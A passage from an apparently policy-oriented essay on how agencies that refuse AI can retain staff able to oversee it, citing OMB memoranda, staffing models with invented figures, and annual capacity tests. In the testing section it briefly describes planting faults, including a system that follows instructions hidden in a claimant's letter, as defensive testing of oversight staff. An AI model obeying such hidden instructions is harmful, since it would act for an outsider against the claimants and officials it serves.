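| Regulatory sandbox | Some practice for supervisors | Good for products in the trial | Some | Good, on a small scale | Uses powers the regulator already has |
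| Trials on past cases | Good practice for the agency's own staff | Needs a supplier's consent or an open-weight model | Strong for the agency's own tasks | Partial | None |
| Staff exchange | Strong for a few people | Borrowed from the host | Some | Strong | None |
| Shared expert pool | Borrowed | Depends on the pool's agreements | Good | Some, from other agencies | None |
| Mandatory disclosure | None | Documents only | None | Good if reports are detailed | Needs a law or a contract |

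The ratings are judgements, since nobody has compared these options in a controlled study. A benefits office with little money could start with trials on past cases and an exchange with a neighbouring office, which cover its own tasks and much of daily use. A regulator has more reason to start with disclosure and a sandbox, but it will need at least a few testers to check what companies report. Both would still depend on someone else for the newest closed models.

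## Write the refusal and test whether capacity holds

An institution can choose sensible ways to learn without deploying AI and still drop them when money runs short or the managers who chose them leave. Writing them into the refusal makes them harder to drop, because the document can specify the staff, the budget and the date a report is due.

US federal agencies already have to put something similar in writing. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, requires each agency to publish a plan for following the government's rules on AI. An agency that neither uses nor expects to use the AI those rules cover can publish a written determination to that effect instead. Agencies must publish one or the other again every two years until 2036.

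The Permitting Council (2025), which coordinates federal permits for large infrastructure projects, posted a two-sentence determination dated 1 October. It includes no reasons, staff names or date for reconsideration, and OMB does not ask for any of these. The Council has also planned to help more agencies adopt PermitAI, an Energy Department tool, according to S&P Global. By June 2026 the Council's director was promoting AI tools for three agencies, at a cost of $14 million (Bloomberg Government's *White House Deploys AI to Speed Environmental Permitting* (2026)). The Council announced that one of these tools is meant to speed up environmental reviews of broadband projects.

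This does not contradict the determination, because other agencies will use the tools. The Council may also have had no need for AI of its own, which is different from refusing it. But an agency that helps pay for AI has to judge whether the AI works, and the determination did not mention that responsibility.

### State what is refused and why

The word "AI" is too vague for a refusal. OMB's rules exclude common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors. OMB's companion memorandum on purchasing, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), tells agencies to consider whether a product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. An agency can therefore truthfully report that it uses no covered AI while its staff accept sentences suggested by a word processor. An institution that refuses AI may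 adopt the same exclusion or a stricter rule, but it has to choose. It could mark each use on a list of everyday uses as allowed or refused. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) contains a suitable list, which includes transcribing meetings, sorting email, drafting documents and writing code.

It is risky for a refusal to borrow a category from someone else's rules, because the category's meaning can change. Suppose an agency refuses only "high-impact" AI. OMB presumes that AI used to screen job applicants is high-impact, but only if its output is a principal basis for the decision. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the federal personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category. The agency could then use AI to help choose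 its staff without changing its refusal. A refusal that names the task ("no AI scores, ranks or rejects applicants") takes longer to write but is harder to reinterpret.

Later managers need to know the reasons for a refusal so they can tell what would have to change before reversing it. For example, a benefits office might refuse a fraud detector because nobody has shown that it treats different groups of claimants equally. A good trial could remove that objection, but no improvement in accuracy would remove the objection that claimants are entitled to a human decision.

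OMB requires agencies to document the potential effects "of using or not using AI" only when they are preparing to deploy a high-impact system, so an agency that decides against deployment doesn't have to. It should still document those effects, including what the public loses through slower service. A year later, someone can show two managers the written refusal and a new product and ask whether the product is allowed. If they disagree, the agency needs to redraft the refusal.

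### List what the institution must still oversee

A benefits office that uses no AI may still have to judge an AI feature in its payments software, a contractor's use of AI to read medical reports, and a system that ministers might order it to adopt. A regulator would mostly have to judge other organisations' systems.

OMB's memorandum on using AI is little help with this step, because it does not cover the regulation of AI outside government. A regulator could publish a determination of non-use and satisfy OMB without considering whether it can examine the AI of the companies it supervises. In its more useful memorandum on purchasing AI, OMB warns that vendors will increasingly use AI to carry out contracts in ways the government may not anticipate, and tells agencies to decide when to require disclosure. An institution that refuses AI needs a disclosure requirement more than most, because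 its contractors may be the main users of AI in its work.

Each entry should state the decision the institution will face, who will make it, how quickly and on what evidence. For the payments software, the head of payments might have 30 days to decide whether to keep a new fraud check switched off, and would need the check's error rates on the office's own claims. Entries this specific show which skills the office needs, so it can base its staffing on them instead of on last year's budget. Products change too fast for any list to be complete, but if most of the AI that reaches the office was not on the list, the office is not looking hard enough.

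### Name the staff and access to keep

A promise to "maintain expertise" is easy to break without anyone noticing, so the refusal should name the posts to be kept. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, point out that agencies need people who can buy, test and monitor AI systems, and decide when to change or retire them. An institution that refuses AI has less to monitor, but it still needs testers and someone who could buy a system quickly.

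OMB requires every agency it covers to have a Chief AI Officer with significant expertise in AI, with no exception for agencies that don't use AI. This guarantees one named person, who may already have a full-time job as the agency's chief information officer. OMB also tells agencies to focus recruitment on people who have designed and deployed AI systems. That is good advice for a refusing institution too, because its staff cannot get this experience on the job.

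The institution has to define competence before it can count competent staff. The UK government's *Core Regulatory Skills Framework* lists 20 skills that regulators need at different levels of seniority, but these are general regulatory skills. A stricter definition for AI would require that, in the past year, the person has designed and run a test of an AI system and defended the results against someone who disagreed. Few people will meet this definition at first.

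The refusal should also list the systems these staff may run and state that testing is exempt, since a ban on all use can stop examiners as well as caseworkers from running them.

### An invented agency with 12 competent staff

Suppose an agency has refused AI and employs 12 people competent to oversee it. It loses 15 per cent of them a year and needs 8. All these numbers are invented. If it replaces nobody, the number left after t years is:

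N = 12 × 0.85ᵗ

The agency needs 8 competent staff and has 10.2 after one year, 8.7 after two and 7.4 after three. If people leave steadily, the number drops below 8 about halfway through year three. If hiring and training take two years, the agency would have to start recruiting within the first six months to avoid any shortage. Starting at the end of year one, when it still has about two more people than it needs, would leave it short of staff until the end of year three.

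Two competent recruits a year would keep the number of competent people above 12 without any deployment. If the recruits first need two years' training, the number dips to 10.2 and then slowly recovers. If trainees also leave at 15 per cent a year, two recruits yield about 1.4 competent people, and the team eventually settles at just under 10, which is still enough.

An agency that deploys AI without recruiting keeps 12 overseers only if 1.8 users a year become competent to oversee it. In an office with 60 users, that is about one in 33, but routine users may never learn to test the system. Deployment also gives the agency more systems to oversee. If the need rises from 8 overseers to 10, an agency that gains none from recruitment or from among its users falls short in year two.

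The table shows the first year-end at which the agency has too few people if it replaces nobody, and how many recruits would prevent any decline.

| Staff lost each year | Needs 6 | Needs 8 | Needs 10 | Competent recruits a year to stay at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Year 7 | Year 4 | Year 2 | 1.2 |
| 15% | Year 5 | Year 3 | Year 2 | 1.8 |
| 25% | Year 3 | Year 2 | Year 1 | 3.0 |

A refusal could reduce the agency's capacity by causing more staff to leave. If people who want to work with AI leave because of the refusal and the loss rate rises from 15 to 25 per cent, the agency falls short a year sooner. The agency should therefore record why people leave as well as how many do.

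The model leaves out luck, which matters in a small team. If each person independently has a 15 per cent chance of leaving each year, the chance that fewer than 8 remain after two years is roughly one in five, even though the average is 8.7. The model also treats everyone as interchangeable, but the first person to leave may be the only one who knows how to test for bias.

Its worst omission is that knowledge goes out of date. Suppose this happens to a fifth of the remaining staff each year without practice. The agency then has 8.2 competent people after one year and 5.5 after two. Hiring two recruits a year is no longer enough, because the number still falls to 8.1 in year three and 7.5 in year four. The one-fifth is a guess, since nobody seems to have measured how quickly this kind of knowledge goes out of date.

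### Fund practice

If each of the 12 spends one day a week testing AI systems, practice takes up the equivalent of 2.4 full-time posts. Without practice, if a fifth of the staff fell out of date each year, the agency would need 3.8 recruits a year instead of 1.8 to keep 12 competent people. Each recruit trains for two years, so the two extra a year would mean about four more people in training at any time. In this example, practice therefore takes less staff time than training replacements, provided a day a week is enough to keep people current.

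The money needs its own budget line, and managers have to protect the time for practice. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six officials at six German federal, state and municipal agencies. They described workloads so heavy that staff saw overseeing imperfect tools, or working out how to evaluate a model, as an extra burden. Six people recruited through a course on AI don't represent German government, let alone other governments, but anyone who has had to fit training around a backlog will recognize the complaint. If staff record their practice hours, the figures will show within months if a manager keeps using that time for claims.

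Some practice may come from a small pilot. OMB exempts a pilot from its minimum safeguards for high-impact AI if the pilot is limited in scale and duration, the agency's Chief AI Officer certifies it, and the people affected can opt out where possible. An institution that refused AI for fear of harm should adopt these limits but still apply the safeguards. It should also set an end date so that the pilot does not quietly become the deployment the institution refused.

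### Set review dates and conditions for reconsidering

In the agencies that Schmitz and colleagues studied, events such as a new project or feature prompted project teams to consult the units responsible for matters such as data protection. After approval, officials did not generally treat oversight as a continuing job. Few such events occur in an institution that refuses AI, so nobody may have cause to revisit the refusal, and only a scheduled date will reliably prompt a review.

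Reviewing a refusal every year is better than waiting the two years that OMB allows for determinations of non-use. In the invented agency, reviewers would find 8.7 competent staff after two years, more than the 8 it needs, and could reasonably conclude that staffing was adequate. But it would already be too late to train replacements before the shortage, and by the next review, at the end of year four, only 6.3 would remain. OMB is stricter about waivers from its safeguards. The Chief AI Officer must certify these waivers every year and may not delegate the task. A refusal deserves similar treatment. Reviewing it more than once a year would take up staff time and give suppliers more occasions to lobby.

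The institution should decide in advance what would make it reconsider its refusal between reviews. A benefits office might reconsider if a system made fewer errors than its own staff on recent claims, if a new law required faster decisions, or if its main software supplier stopped selling a version without AI. If the office is short of competent staff, it should recruit more. The shortage should not by itself lift the refusal, because the office would then adopt AI when it was least able to judge it.

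These duties are more likely to last if they are binding. Schmitz and colleagues found that well-established oversight generally existed only where the law required it. An agency cannot usually pass a law, but it can put the review in its formal rules and publish the result. If the text is identical two years in a row, the review was probably a formality, because the field changes so fast.

### Prepare for sudden adoption

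A crisis or a change of minister can end a refusal within weeks, so the institution should do as much of the work of adopting AI as it can beforehand. In their published plans, the US futures regulator, the Export-Import Bank and the Federal Housing Finance Agency reported no high-impact uses of AI but briefly described how they would assess future ones, according to FedScoop.

A draft contract is the easiest thing to prepare, because OMB has already listed most of what it should contain. The vendor must give the agency the access and time it needs for an independent evaluation. If the vendor runs the tests, its results must be detailed enough for others to reproduce, where practicable. The contract may not stop officials from telling colleagues how the vendor tests. OMB also encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before it goes live, or that the vendor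 restore the old one. Terms on knowledge transfer and portable data make it easier to leave the vendor. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reported that the General Services Administration's own contract language for AI was due to take effect on 19 October 2026, with some changes that industry groups had requested. Agencies could start from that text after checking that it still gives them what they need.

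The institution should also keep test cases ready, with a secure place to run them and a plan for starting with a small share of the work. It should decide before adoption which results would make it stop, because an error limit set then is harder to argue away once staff rely on the system. OMB requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI if they cannot properly reduce its risks.

AI agents need a different plan from a system that only gives advice. Schmitz and colleagues argue that separate expert units cannot keep up with the number of events agents produce, so the departments doing the work will have to share the oversight, with some central control. Twelve specialists could not watch agents that handle thousands of claims a day. An agency that expects to need agents should therefore train some of its caseworkers to oversee them before it deploys any.

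Once a year, the head of the institution could announce a mock order to adopt AI within 60 days and ask staff to produce the contract, the test plan and the names of the people responsible. The preparation has failed if the draft contract covers only chatbots, or if the person in charge of testing has left and nobody has taken over.

### Test capacity every year

An institution can complete all these steps on paper and still be unable to oversee AI. Prabhakar and colleagues, whose framework scores national AI policies by their texts, warn against treating a documented commitment as proof that it was carried out.

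Many regulators assess themselves. *The AI Regulatory Capability Framework and Self-Assessment Tool* lets a regulator rate its ability to regulate AI at three levels of detail, from a summary down to individual activities. The Australian Department of Finance's *About the Regulator Maturity Self-Assessment tool* describes a general tool that regulators can use to compare their capability with their own earlier ratings. They then send the results to the department and draw up an action plan, according to its *Regulator Maturity Model Self-Assessment User Guide* (2025). These tools are cheap and cover matters that a technical exercise misses, such as legal powers. But people rating their own office have a reason to be generous, and those who have fallen behind may not know what they are missing, so it makes sense to use the ratings to decide where to test.

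Someone who neither wrote the refusal nor manages the staff should run the tests. Similarly, OMB requires someone at the agency who took no part in developing a high-impact AI system to review its impact assessment.

The first test is a timed evaluation of an unfamiliar system. Staff get ten working days to answer a practical question, such as whether a product is fit to sort disability claims. They can do this without the source code by sending the system questions and studying its answers, a method that OMB accepts for testing before deployment. An outside expert who has spent longer with the system then marks their report. A report that arrives on time but mostly repeats the supplier's brochure fails. Because each year's system will differ in difficulty, the assessor should also have new staff evaluate an older system that earlier recruits attempted.

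For the second test, outsiders plant faults in a system and staff try to find them. The system might apply last year's income limit, do worse on claims written in poor English, or follow instructions hidden in a claimant's letter. Staff also get some versions without planted faults, because otherwise a team that reports everything as a fault would get full marks. If staff find 14 of 20 faults one year and 11 the next, the difference could easily be chance, but a fall from 14 to 5 would be hard to explain by chance.

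The third test measures how many of a supplier's claims staff can verify unaided. The assessor might take 30 statements from a product's documentation, such as statements about its accuracy on certain cases or how long it keeps personal data. Suppose staff can check 12 alone and 10 more with the supplier's help, while nobody outside the supplier could check the other 8. The score is 12 out of 22, leaving out those 8 because better staff could not have verified them either. The assessor should include a few statements known to be false, to catch staff who confirm a claim by finding it repeated elsewhere in the documentation.

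Comparing the scores with the staffing figures can suggest why oversight has weakened. If the agency still counts 12 people as competent but they find far fewer faults, their knowledge is probably out of date and they need more practice. If the scores fall as people leave, the agency needs to recruit or raise pay. To tell whether the refusal caused the decline, it would also have to compare its scores with those of a similar agency that uses AI.
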